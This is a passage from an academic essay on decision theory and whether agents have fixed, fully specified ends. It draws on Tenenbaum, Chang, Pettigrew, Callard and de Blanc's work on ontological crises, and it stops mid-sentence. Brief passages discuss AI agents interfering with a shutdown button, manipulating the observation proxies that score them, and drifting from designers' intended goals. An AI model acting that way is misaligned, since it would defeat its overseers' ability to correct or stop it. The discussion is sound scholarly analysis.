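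Critics responded that adding a money pump for completeness to the complete class theorem would supply what Thornley said was missing. But that money pump works only against an agent that accepts any trade it has no preference about, and an agent with Thornley's policy refuses some of those trades. The gap is hard to work around because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The argument still appears in introductions to the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. It adds that reinforcement learning gives an agent an explicit objective anyway, and that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power.

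Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result than Thornley's. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and follows any acceptable plan unless, at an earlier stage, that plan was worse than another acceptable one. If its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, the agent avoids foreseeable losses, even when uncertain about future events.

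An agent like this might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it still does not prefer hay to water. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that under the rule the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, because it acts as if they were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen replied that an agent choosing among A, A+ and B might take B now and A+ if it faced the same options again, so choosing B does not show that it prefers B. Petersen also proved that repeated choices never fill all the gaps in the agent's preferences, even when it meets options it had never considered.

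Wentworth rightly says that an observer can fit a utility function to one finished course of action, but an observer can do the same for a stone, so the fit is weak evidence about what the agent prefers. The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley has proposed designing AI agents with no preference between being shut down sooner and later, which is meant to remove their reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth wants such gaps in preference to show up in what the agent does, and Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences alone would not make an agent safe to shut down.

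### Choosing by commitment

Vera has to enrol somewhere, but her reasons do not settle which career to choose. Chang's solution is that Vera can create a new reason. *Given reasons* come from facts that do not depend on her will, such as a dentist's salary, while *will-based reasons* come from her commitment. If her given reasons are on a par, she can commit to some feature of poetry, such as the long hours alone with a single line, and that commitment gives her a reason to become a poet. Alternatively, she can *drift*, choosing poetry intentionally but without commitment, perhaps because the poetry course sent its forms first. She may attend the same classes and write the same poems whether she commits or drifts.

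On Chang's account, commitments create reasons only when the given reasons are on a par. Without this limit, anyone could make a foolish plan sensible by adopting it. Wallace's man sets his heart on buying rum at midnight, but his given reasons favour staying at home, so his commitment gives him no reason to buy it.

Goodman uses Chang's account to argue that machine learning cannot settle hard choices. He concludes that the reward hypothesis fails wherever options are on a par. He thinks inverse reinforcement learning also fails, because a person may have no complete set of preferences to infer until she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a different reason for that failure.

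Goodman's main example is a hiring program that has to be fair to men and women. Its designers might want its probability estimates to be equally reliable for both sexes. They might also want well-qualified men and women to get the same average score, and likewise for poorly qualified men and women. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these conditions are generally incompatible. Goodman argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a program can apply it.

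Incompatible definitions may not be on a par, since one might be better. Goodman's wider conclusion, that AI cannot resolve hard choices, also needs more support. A program that uses a set of functions can detect that neither option is better and pick one at random. By Chang's standard, the program would be picking without committing, but Goodman assumes without argument that only people can commit.

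His point about timing is stronger. Once Vera has committed to poetry, a single function that ranks poetry above even the better-paid dentistry may fit her choices. But nobody could have written that function before she chose, because until then nothing about her put poetry first.

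## Ends that are not fully settled in advance

Kant assumes that every human being wills to be happy, but argues that nobody can say definitely and consistently what he wills in doing so, whereas Vera could describe the two careers she had to choose between. Happiness, as Kant understands it, is the greatest possible well-being, now and in every future circumstance. People learn what makes them happy only from experience, and no finite being has experience of a whole life in advance. Riches may bring envy and anxiety, and knowledge may only make unavoidable evils clearer. A long life may be a long misery, and good health may allow excesses that a weaker body would have prevented. Kant concludes that a person would have to be omniscient to know what would make him truly happy.

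Kant concludes that nobody can give commands for achieving happiness the way a geometer can for bisecting a line. In his view, one can only counsel habits such as diet, frugality, courtesy and reserve, which promote well-being on average. If the means to happiness were certain, anyone who willed happiness would also will those means.

Kant's examples mostly concern ignorance of consequences, which is compatible with an objective function. A man who doesn't know whether riches will bring him envy can estimate the chance and maximise his expected utility, and an omniscient adviser might still be able to write down the function he is trying to maximise. But nobody can estimate how likely riches are to make him happy without some idea of what would count as his being happy. If the man's own idea is as indefinite as Kant thinks, the adviser would have to settle the end before calculating the means.

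### Actions under way

Much smaller ends than happiness are open in this way, as the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), a summary of his book *Rational Powers in Action*. He calls an end indeterminate if its content doesn't fully settle what counts as realising it. Someone writing a book has usually not decided how good or how long it must be, or when she must finish, and the book becomes determinate only through the writing. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, distinguishes three sources of this openness. The content of the end may be vague, the agent's first idea of it may not rule out some results she would not accept, and she may not have settled how well she has to do.

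Any theory of how to pursue one's ends takes some attitudes as given and describes how a rational agent responds to them. In decision theory, she starts from her preferences at a given moment and arrives at a choice. In Tenenbaum's theory, she reasons from an action already under way to another action, as when she makes batter because she is making a cake. Her only principle of reasoning is close to Kant's, and requires her to take sufficient means to the ends she is pursuing. Tenenbaum derives from it a ban on pursuing ends that she knows she cannot attain together. She has to drop or revise one of them, but the theory does not specify which, because Tenenbaum thinks a theory of means and ends should not prescribe what people care about.

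In arguing against starting from momentary preferences, Tenenbaum describes a subway ride to work during which he stared into space. At each moment he could have marked a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had a higher utility, he fell short of the decision theorist's ideal. Decision theorists usually excuse this by adding that people with limited minds should rely on rules of thumb. Tenenbaum thinks there is nothing to excuse, since he was riding to work and he got there. His ends of reading novels and doing his job also don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work.

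### The cake and the radio

Actions that take time usually have gaps. While baking a cake, a man turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. He does not check on the cat or listen to the radio for the sake of the cake, but baking it still limits what he can do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, the man says he can't come because he is baking.

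A man baking a cake before work can't listen to the radio for ever, because the whipped eggs will turn to mush and he has to leave. But he has not settled how tasty the cake must be or how soon it must be ready. There seems to be no last millisecond at which he could return to the kitchen and still bake an acceptable cake. One more millisecond of radio makes no difference to the cake, and he enjoys the radio, so at every moment he prefers to go on listening. If he always acts on that preference, he will never bake the cake.

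Tenenbaum concludes that the man must have permission to go back to the eggs even though he would rather listen, because he could not pursue the cake at all if reason required him to take his most preferred option at every moment. He also concludes that the man must use this permission at some point, since otherwise he would not take sufficient means to his end. But reason does not require him to use it at any particular moment, because he could always have stopped listening a millisecond later.

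It follows that someone can be irrational over an hour without being irrational at any moment in it. At each moment the man was free to go on listening, but over the hour he failed to take the means to an end he was pursuing all along. In Tenenbaum's terms, an agent's rationality over an interval does not "supervene" on her rationality at each moment, meaning that the second does not determine the first. He thinks this is why people procrastinate so easily, since reading one more post on social media never harms anyone's career.

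Simon recommended searching for a good enough option, which he called satisficing, because people lack the time and computing power to find the best one. Tenenbaum thinks that even an agent with unlimited powers would have to satisfice, because if another millisecond of radio is always an improvement, there is no best combination of radio and cake.

All this depends on there being no last safe moment, and Tenenbaum allows that there may be one that nobody can know. A decision theorist can treat that possibility as an ordinary risk. Suppose an acceptable cake is worth 60 minutes of radio to the man, and his chance of still baking one after a break of t minutes is 1 − (t/60)². The expected value of the break, measured in minutes of radio, is then

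60 × [1 − (t/60)²] + t = 60 + t − t²/60

which is highest at 30 minutes. On this account, another millisecond is never quite harmless. It lowers the chance of a cake by too little to notice, and after half an hour even that small loss outweighs the radio.

The calculation requires an exact number of minutes of radio that the cake is worth to the man and a sharp line between cakes he would and would not accept, but his end determines neither. A theorist could infer the number from when the man gets up, but the man might just as sensibly have got up five minutes later.

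### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's main argument against a hidden best moment uses a 1990 puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and she cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week she can stay where she is or move up one setting for $10,000, but she can never move down. Every step seems worth taking, but at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of the device. Tenenbaum raises the payment to $100,000 a step.

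The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. As with Ana's circular trades, no utility function fits these preferences. But Ana paid to end up where she began, whereas the self-torturer only wants more money without too much pain.

A decision theorist will reply that at least one of her preferences is a mistake. If the pain at 1,000 outweighs $100 million, and the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps, then the average step does her more than $100,000 worth of harm. At least one step must therefore do harm that outweighs its $100,000 payment, even if she can't feel it, and she should stop before the first such step.

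Tenenbaum tests this answer with a one-time offer. Suppose the right place to stop is setting n. Another woman has never worn the device, but her bad back hurts exactly as much as setting n would. Researchers offer her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting n + 1. She can't tell the two levels apart, and she has been hoping to renovate her kitchen. If the step from n to n + 1 is a bad bargain, she ought to refuse, but Tenenbaum finds it implausible that accepting would be irrational. Tenenbaum notes in the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III* that the comparison assumes both women are equally rich. Otherwise, $100,000 might matter less to a woman who had already earned millions from the dial.

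In Tenenbaum's theory, the two women differ because only the self-torturer faces a series of steps that threatens her end of living a relatively pain-free life. Because she has that end, she may refuse money she would prefer to take, and she must do so at some point before the pain becomes unacceptable. The intuition about the woman with the bad back is strong, but so is the decision theorist's arithmetic. Anyone who sides with Tenenbaum has to deny that the harm of turning the dial all the way up is the sum of the harms of the individual steps.

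### Working out what an end consists in

If the baker doesn't know exactly what he wants when he starts, he has to work it out along the way. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is deliberation about ends. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Many readers have taken him to mean that desire or character supplies the end and deliberation only finds the means. On this reading, an objective function could be complete before anyone starts to deliberate.

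Aurel Kolnai opposed this picture in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), arguing that weighing competing ends is central to deliberation. David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975) that Aristotle himself had not held it. The Greek phrase for what contributes to an end covers the parts of the end as well as the tools for producing it. In one of Wiggins's examples, someone wants an interesting holiday. Such a person usually has only a vague description of what he wants, and he has to work out which of the holidays he could actually take would count as interesting. If he decides to walk across the Pyrenees, the walk is the interesting holiday rather than a tool for producing it.

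Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) developed this idea into an account of how to deal rationally with conflicting ends. Specifying an end means adding detail about what would realise it, and a good specification makes a person's ends fit together better. For example, a man torn between his career and his children might decide that being a good father requires him to be home for dinner but not to attend every school match. This reduces the conflict without measuring both ends on one scale.

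Aristotle's doctor never asks whether to heal, but when a ninety-year-old's knee hurts, he has to work out whether healing means a new joint or just less pain and fewer stairs. The example does not settle the harder question of whether his end already contained the answer. A man who hates his walk across the Pyrenees has found out that it was not what he wanted, which suggests that he had some standard from the start. But several very different holidays might have met that standard, and his original idea did not determine which one to take.

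Ana's contract raises the same issue. Her expected utilities were calculated as if she already knew what "a good book" would be. Suppose she is writing about her grandmother. She could write a scholarly biography with full notes or a short personal portrait, and a change that would improve one might ruin the other. If she chooses the portrait, she also begins to settle what counts as a weak chapter and when the draft is finished. She cannot rank every possible manuscript before she starts, because she does not yet have the standards she would need. By the time she has them, she will already have done much of the deliberating. She can still use the rough numbers to choose between rewriting and polishing, but not to decide what the book should become.

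Ana also has the baker's problem. Andreou's *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time* sets out five conditions from Tenenbaum's book that fit her well. Finishing her own book takes many sessions of work, and missing any one session would not stop her from finishing. On many days she would rather do something else, and if she always did, she would never finish. But whenever she could work, she would rather work than have no book at all.

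### Vague values and whole patterns

Perhaps a more flexible objective function could give the same result. A set of utility functions, like the set that represented Vera's preferences, could represent vagueness about how much pain matters. Suppose that in the self-torturer's set, the function that gives pain the most weight makes setting 20 the best place to stop, the function that gives it the least weight makes setting 60 the best, and the others fall in between. She may then stop anywhere from 20 to 60, which looks much like Tenenbaum's permission.

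But this range has exact boundaries. If each step above 60 is a loss according to every function in the set, a woman whose back hurts as much as setting 61 would have to refuse the researchers' $100,000. The set also can't reproduce the self-torturer's original preferences, because if every function ranked each setting above the one below it, every function would also rank 1,000 above 0.

Scoring whole patterns of action works better. A function over histories can rank stopping above continuing at the sixty-first step up the dial, and still rank accepting above refusing when a woman with a bad back is offered a single step. It can also give a high score to every pattern of work that leaves Ana with an acceptable book and an acceptable amount of leisure, whichever days she takes off. This captures much of what Tenenbaum wants, including the idea that rationality applies to the whole stretch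 of time.

However, if all acceptable patterns get the same score, the function does not score improvements higher, even when they have no downside. Tenenbaum agrees that people should make such improvements. Someone building a house should use bricks instead of straw, even if a straw house would be acceptable. A family choosing between two hikes should take the one that is better for exercise, scenery and company. But a function that gives every such improvement a higher score must do the same for every extra millisecond of radio that leaves the cake unharmed, which brings back the original puzzle. The theorist also has to say where the acceptable patterns end. Any exact boundary seems arbitrary, and a gradual one brings back the trade-off between radio and cake, with its exact best moment.

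Tenenbaum argues that theories with gaps or imprecise preferences still start from the wrong basic attitudes. He thinks ends come first and generate preferences only in some places. Building a house, for example, gives the builder a preference for bricks. People can also form preferences on reflection. Tenenbaum follows a Brazilian football team, but he leaves an important match when his child is in distress because he has the further end of putting his children's welfare ahead of the team. Where ends generate a detailed ranking, as they do with money, he is happy to use decision theory.

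This answer is effective against the identity claim. If a theorist has to ask which patterns would count as writing an acceptable book before assigning any scores, Ana's end explains the function rather than the reverse. The answer is much weaker against the representation claim, because a function can rank her options correctly even if her reasoning doesn't start from it. The specification claim faces the most serious problem, because nobody can list the acceptable patterns until Ana decides what kind of book she is writing.

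### What counts as enough

In 2023, Philosophical Inquiries published five philosophers' comments on Tenenbaum's book and his replies. Some of the comments concern how an agent can tell whether she has done enough.

Andreou accepts that the self-torturer cannot maximise, but thinks "good enough" sets the wrong standard. If the self-torturer would find it satisfactory to stop at setting 0, with no pain and no money, but great to stop at 20, then stopping at 0 would be foolish. Andreou therefore distinguishes ranking options against each other from sorting them into categories such as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good and great. The self-torturer's rankings are circular, but her categories may rise from satisfactory to great and then fall to terrible. Andreou proposes that when every option has another ranked above it, an agent should pick one that falls squarely within the highest category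 available.

Andreou's rule brings back a good deal of maximising. If we numbered the categories from 1 to 5, an agent who followed the rule would make that number as high as possible. The categories would have vague borders, and the numbers would not rank the great settings against one another, but this would still be an objective function. In *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023), Tenenbaum doubts that options as a whole fall into such categories. He accepts categories within a single end, so that a meal can be pretty good or superb. But he does not see what could make a combination of money and pain "great", except perhaps how strongly the agent desires each, and he thinks strength of desire has no place in a theory of instrumental rationality. People do seem to judge combinations, though, as when someone calls a job terrible because the salary doesn't make up for the hours.

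Standards can also fall too low. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, points out that Tenenbaum's principles let people revise conflicting ends however they like, so a woman with too many commitments could decide to do them all badly. The principles do not distinguish cases where it is prudent to do just enough of everything from cases where it would be better to give something up. Piper similarly objected that Simon's agents could hardly ever be disappointed.

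Tenenbaum gives a partial answer using a character called Shifter, who sets out to find the Holy Grail but abandons the quest when she hears of a dangerous rabbit on the way. She never fails to take the means to an end she still has, because she drops the end first. Tenenbaum thinks she has a defect of the will, cowardice, which restricts the ends she can pursue. Paul objects that such restrictions can be useful, for instance to someone who is prone to temptation. Tenenbaum replies that a restriction can happen to be useful and still be a defect. He holds his pen oddly and cannot write with a fountain pen, and this would limit him as a writer even if he were allergic to ink. But his account does not cover the woman with too many commitments, who may not be cowardly.

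Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, asks how a requirement to do enough can guide anyone's choice now. He wants to read *War and Peace* on holiday, but each day at the beach he would rather swim, and the principle does not require him to read on any particular day. Whether he complies may even depend on what he does later. Tenenbaum describes wasting the early days of a book project on football, then adopting a stricter routine and finishing a decent book. He considers himself rational throughout, because his own efforts produced the book. But while he was watching football, he could not rely on finding a routine that worked, so he could not tell whether he was complying. Mayr finds it more natural to say that Tenenbaum was irrational at first and then corrected himself.

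Tenenbaum replies that "often enough" is all the guidance reason can give. A skydiver at the open door may take a little time to collect herself, but she has to jump soon, and no theory could specify the exact moment. People who need stricter guidance can adopt a policy, such as writing 2,000 words a week, though a strict policy may keep them indoors on a beautiful day. His reply works better for the skydiver, who has only a few minutes, than for an author who has written nothing for a year and needs to know whether she is still on course.

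Mayr would add a principle against relying too heavily on one's later self. Michael Bratman argued that a self-torturer who has decided to stop at setting 25 should do so, because if she abandons that decision she can expect to continue to 1,000. Tenenbaum objected that she may have no reason to expect this. Mayr answers that when the highest setting brings agony, a significant risk of reaching it is reason enough to stop.

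Andreou also questions whether a person who fails over a long period is rational at every moment of it. Someone who has just turned on the oven is already making a cake, even if she never finishes it. Similarly, a woman who keeps putting off her book may already be frittering away her life, and may therefore be irrational at that moment. Tenenbaum replies that a person can be crossing a street without ever reaching the other side, but was killing a man only if the man dies. Tenenbaum thinks frittering away a life is more like killing, so if the woman reforms, she was not frittering hers away. On either view, an observer cannot judge her afternoon on the sofa without knowing what longer course of action it belongs to.

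### Ends without actions, and actions without certainty

Tenenbaum's theory starts from actions, but people can have ends they have not yet acted on. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero imagines that he has decided to swim in a race tomorrow. He believes that he must register online, but registration is about to close and he does not intend to register. He already seems irrational, although he has done nothing towards the race. Tenenbaum can say that the action has begun with a gap, but if Brunero never does anything towards the race, there is no action for the gap to be part of. Brunero suggests counting intentions for the future among the basic attitudes.

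Tenenbaum replies that a swimmer who turns down a party because of the race has already started to pursue the race. If he has done nothing, the fault may be that his beliefs about what he will do are inconsistent. Brunero's remedy seems simpler, and it would not lead back to decision theory, since an intention to swim is a commitment to an end rather than a comparison of outcomes.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Tenenbaum first states his principles for agents who know how to attain their ends. He thinks that someone who does not know whether she can do something can only try to do it, which is a different action. During the pandemic, he set out to travel to Rio de Janeiro, then realised that he might not find flights. From then on he could at most *try* to travel there. He uses the same distinction to defend people in Allais's example who prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble.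 They know that they will make a million, whereas those who gamble are only trying to make money, so it may be rationally permissible for people who choose the guaranteed million to depart from their usual attitude to risk.

Paul objects that uncertainty does not replace the original end with the end of trying to achieve it. Staying out all night before a marathon may be compatible with trying to complete it the next day, but a rational runner rules it out because her end is to complete the marathon and she would probably fail.

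Brunero illustrates the problem with Patty, a philosophy department chair who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but on principle she lobbies a committee instead, which may not work. She knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, which Tenenbaum's theory forbids, yet her reasoning seems sound. Tenenbaum can say that her end is now only to try to get a hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. But then he must also excuse a different Patty, who could secure the post by collecting some papers from the mathematics building but stays away because she has a phobia of it. Tenenbaum accepts this result if her phobia makes the visit so unpleasant that avoiding the building becomes one of her ends.

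Decision theory has the advantage here because Ana doesn't know whether she can write a good book. Estimating her chances of success under each plan helps her choose between plans more than knowing that she is trying to write one. Tenenbaum can use these estimates too, once the results are ranked according to her ends, and he admits that his account of risk needs more work.

Haase doubts that everything people pursue is an action with active parts and gaps. A man with a policy of breaking up fights does not neglect it in a year without fights, and he need not start one to keep the policy going. He follows the policy by how he responds when people fight. Someone may also work on a paper because the work itself is worthwhile, and she is not necessarily irrational if she carries on without aiming to finish on time.

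Happiness fits the theory no better. Tenenbaum describes it as the end of pursuing all one's ends well, with health, wealth and talents as general means to it. But Haase points out that sleep is not a gap in living well. Someone whose ends keep frustrating each other might also conclude that she would be happier without any. Haase compares her to Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers each request with "I would prefer not to." If people are free to pursue whatever they like, as the theory holds, there is no obvious reason to call Bartleby irrational.

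## Ends that change while they are pursued

When Ana decides to write a portrait of her grandmother rather than a biography, she works out what her existing end consists of. If a man trying to lower his blood pressure reads that liquorice raises it and stops eating liquorice, his end stays the same, and he has only learned more about how to attain it. Ends can also change more than this. A man who never cared for classical music and comes to love it has acquired a new end. An eighteenth-century physician who tries to restore his patients' vital force, and then learns that no such force exists, has lost the concept in which he stated his end.

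A fixed objective function can easily represent the liquorice case, because only the man's beliefs change. In the cases of the music lover and the physician, the function itself would have to change, and something would have to determine how.

### Learning what one will like

Some apparent changes of end are really cases of learning. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Richard Pettigrew considers a bet on a coin. If it lands heads, he wins toast with Vegemite, which he has never eaten, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. He can't calculate the bet's expected utility in the usual way because he doesn't know how much he would enjoy the toast, so he treats his own utility function as another unknown fact about the world. Suppose he gives a 70% chance to the toast being worth £3 to him and a 30% chance to it being as bad as losing £2. On average, the toast is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3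 × 2 = £1.50. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 1.50 − 0.5 × 1 = £0.25, so he should take it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that this works for life's largest choices. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she defines a transformative experience as one that nobody can imagine properly without having had it, and that permanently changes what a person cares about. Her examples are becoming a vampire and having a first child. Paul thinks that someone who relies on surveys of other parents is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that he would consult the survey only to find out about himself, and would ignore the respondents if he learned that they differed from him in every other respect. This answers the worry about not knowing what the experience would be like. But if having a child will also change the parent's utility function, the parent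 has to find out about both the current function and the later one, and the two may rank the options differently.

### Choosing for a different self

Pettigrew's own example is adoption. He values time with friends more than time with family, and he knows that adopting would reverse this. Suppose he now gives a childless life a utility of 6 and life with a child 4, but as a parent would give life with the child 8. Adopting is the worse choice under his present function but the better one under the function he would have as a parent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that such choices have no rational answer, because any answer arbitrarily favours one of the two sets of values.

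Pettigrew proposes adding up the utilities that a person's successive selves assign to a life, with a weight for each self. Let β be the weight on his present self and 1 − β the weight on his later self. Adopting then scores 4β + 8(1 − β) = 8 − 4β. Not adopting scores 6, because his values would not change. He should therefore adopt if β is below one half. The sum makes the question precise, but neither utility function determines β. If he gives most weight to selves who resemble him now, he favors his current values just because they are current. If he doesn't, he may have to defer to values he rejects, as a left-wing voter might if he expected to become right-wing.

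A person's current wants may already include how much his future values should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises this possibility with the example of Bob, who might become a happy conspiracy theorist. Bob's current utility function would presumably include how much he wants that later happiness to count. But then his present self decides everything, which is the parochialism Pettigrew wanted to avoid. Pettigrew also cannot settle the matter by asking which values he would like to have. He now wants to value his friends above his family, but if he became a parent he would want to value his family more. He points out that he would need third-order utilities to decide between these two preferences, and those could change as well.

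The sum also puts the 4 and the 8 on one scale. Ana's utilities cannot be compared with her editor's, and a man's utilities before and after he has a child may be no easier to compare. L. A. Paul made this criticism in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, and added that the method treats a person's future selves like other people. In 2019, Pettigrew had already suggested a way to match the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is still an open question.

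She proposes that people choose such experiences for the sake of revelation, meaning the discovery of who they will become. A person can want that before she has a child, so the desire can be a reason for her choice. Agnes Callard objects that the same desire would be just as good a reason to emigrate, so it does not explain why anyone has a child instead.

### Acting for a value one cannot yet grasp

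Callard (2017) argues in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that people often acquire new values gradually and by their own work. She contrasts two ways of changing oneself, *self-cultivation* and *aspiration*. Her example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism because her relatives in Hungary cooked meat for her and she already valued being a good guest. A utility function that ranks hospitality highly can explain this change. Her example of aspiration is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a symphony subscription. He doesn't expect this to relax him or to impress anyone, and it uses up time and money that his other projects need.

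Bill's old utility function cannot explain his behaviour, because it ranks an evening of Brahms below most other evenings. The function he will have as a music lover would explain it, but he does not have that function yet, or he would not have to push himself. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas 2019) discusses another of Callard's examples, in which a student promises herself chocolates if she keeps listening a little longer. A compromise between the two functions, which would give Bill a mild liking for music, also fails to explain his behaviour. Callard argues that a mild desire explains only why someone seeks to satisfy it, not why he tries to strengthen it.

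Callard therefore introduces the proleptic reason, which *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) defines as a reason for pursuing something whose value one cannot yet fully appreciate. One side of it reflects what appeals to the student now, such as a good grade, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. A classmate who wanted only the grade would take a short cut to it, but the student would refuse any short cut that did not help her hear what is good in the music.

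A defender of objective functions can answer that Bill had one desire throughout, to become someone who appreciates music. It ranked high before he bought the subscription and still does, so a single function covers the whole period. Katsafanas makes a related objection from his own experience. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge, so he taught himself to enjoy it. He had enough reason for each run, and he gained more reasons as he got fitter. He also denies that aspirants are unusual in having only a vague idea of their goal. The music student can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand why, which is enough for ordinary theories of intentional action.

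Katsafanas's running looks like self-cultivation, since he valued fresh air from the start. Callard stipulates that Bill has no such motive, and it is hard to know how many real learners are like Bill. Her university example is better evidence, because a student who could already say exactly what she would gain from reading Greek would have little need of the course.

With the higher-order desire included, the representation claim still holds, because a function that gives a high score to histories in which Bill comes to appreciate music will rank his options correctly. But that function is hard to write down. If a drug made Bill adore advertising jingles, he would not count this as success, even though he can't yet say what would be missing. The function could refer to whatever good listeners hear in music, but then somebody has to say who the good listeners are, and Bill is only beginning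 to be able to tell.

### When the concepts disappear

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, meaning its whole model of the world. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

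His remedy is to translate the old utility function into the new model. If U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and φ matches each state of the new model to states of the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives a utility to each new state s. If the matching is uncertain, the new state gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The second column of the table below shows the best matching his program found, and the third shows the resulting utilities. The last column gives the utilities under the same matching for a different goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

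| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

To find φ, the program also looks for a second matching, from old cells to new ones, so that each model can be used to predict the other. Suppose the agent is in new cell 4 and steps right. The program translates this into old cell 3, moves right to old cell 4, and translates back to new cell 5, which is correct. It measures the errors in such predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It adds up the errors for both movements and for what the agent sees, in both directions, and searches for the two matchings with the smallest total.

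With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4, but the translated prediction gives this only a 36% chance and gives new cell 5 about 50%, because it places the agent next to the end half the time. The search also found different matchings from different starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

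A faster search would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the agent's utility function never recorded why a cell was worth reaching. There was no need to record this until the corridor grew. An agent that wanted to stand in the third old cell might have wanted to be in the third cell from the left, or to be next to the right-hand end. These were the same place in the old model, but in the new one they are cells 3 and 4, and the table sends the agent to cell 4 whichever it wanted. Similarly, if the physician wanted to restore vital force so that his patients would recover, he can carry on with other treatments, but if he wanted to restore it for its own sake, he has nothing left to pursue.

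An agent can avoid the crisis if its function scores only its own observations and actions, since these stay the same when its model changes. The case of the repaid debt did not reveal this advantage of scoring histories. But the experience machine showed the drawback, and de Blanc rejects the approach for a similar reason. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its observations are only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out, however, that an agent whose function refers to objects in the world may learn a model that contains nothing matching the description, and then it either fails or keeps searching.

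### Whether a learning agent can keep its final goal

Many writers on the risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because it would judge the change by its current goal, and giving up a goal is usually a poor way to attain it. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects this argument, which he calls the finality argument, because he thinks a goal's meaning and validity both depend on how the agent understands the world.

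Totschnig borrows a question about meaning from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether the bent wires an AI makes are still paper clips once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. The AI's answer will depend on its views about language and purpose, which its designers cannot foresee. More technical definitions only postpone the problem. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and physicists could turn out to be wrong about any of these. A defender of the finality argument may reply that the AI's instruction still has the same wording. Totschnig answers that unchanged wording gives nobody control over what the AI will do.

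Totschnig is right about the wording, but a new understanding of an end need not produce a new end. When chemists discovered that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, thirsty people still wanted the same thing. Totschnig's argument depends on cases in which an agent's discoveries leave several reasonable readings of its goal, as with the fifth cell. In those cases, something other than the goal has to determine which reading the agent follows.

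Totschnig argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. He regards this as incontrovertible, but an agent could know that nothing supports its goal and pursue it anyway. The man in Wallace's example knows that rum at midnight is not worth having but still tracks down the only open shop. To reach his conclusion, Totschnig has to assume that any intelligent agent would drop a goal once it recognised the goal as unjustified, which Bostrom denies.

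*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also supports Bostrom's position, with a proof that it is possible to design an agent that could modify itself in any way at any time but will choose not to. Such an agent's goal can therefore stay fixed. However, the proof concerns deliberate rewriting and does not guarantee that a description of something in the world will keep referring to what the designers meant by it.

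### Objectives that an agent generates

If ends change, a theorist might try to write down the rule by which they change. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule that depends on the agent's own state. His model has two levels. At the lower level the agent has a goal g, which is one of the states it could be in, and it receives a reward of 1 when it is in that state and 0 otherwise. V_g is the total reward it can really expect, with later rewards discounted by γ, and V̂_g is its own estimate of that total. At each step the agent makes a prediction error:

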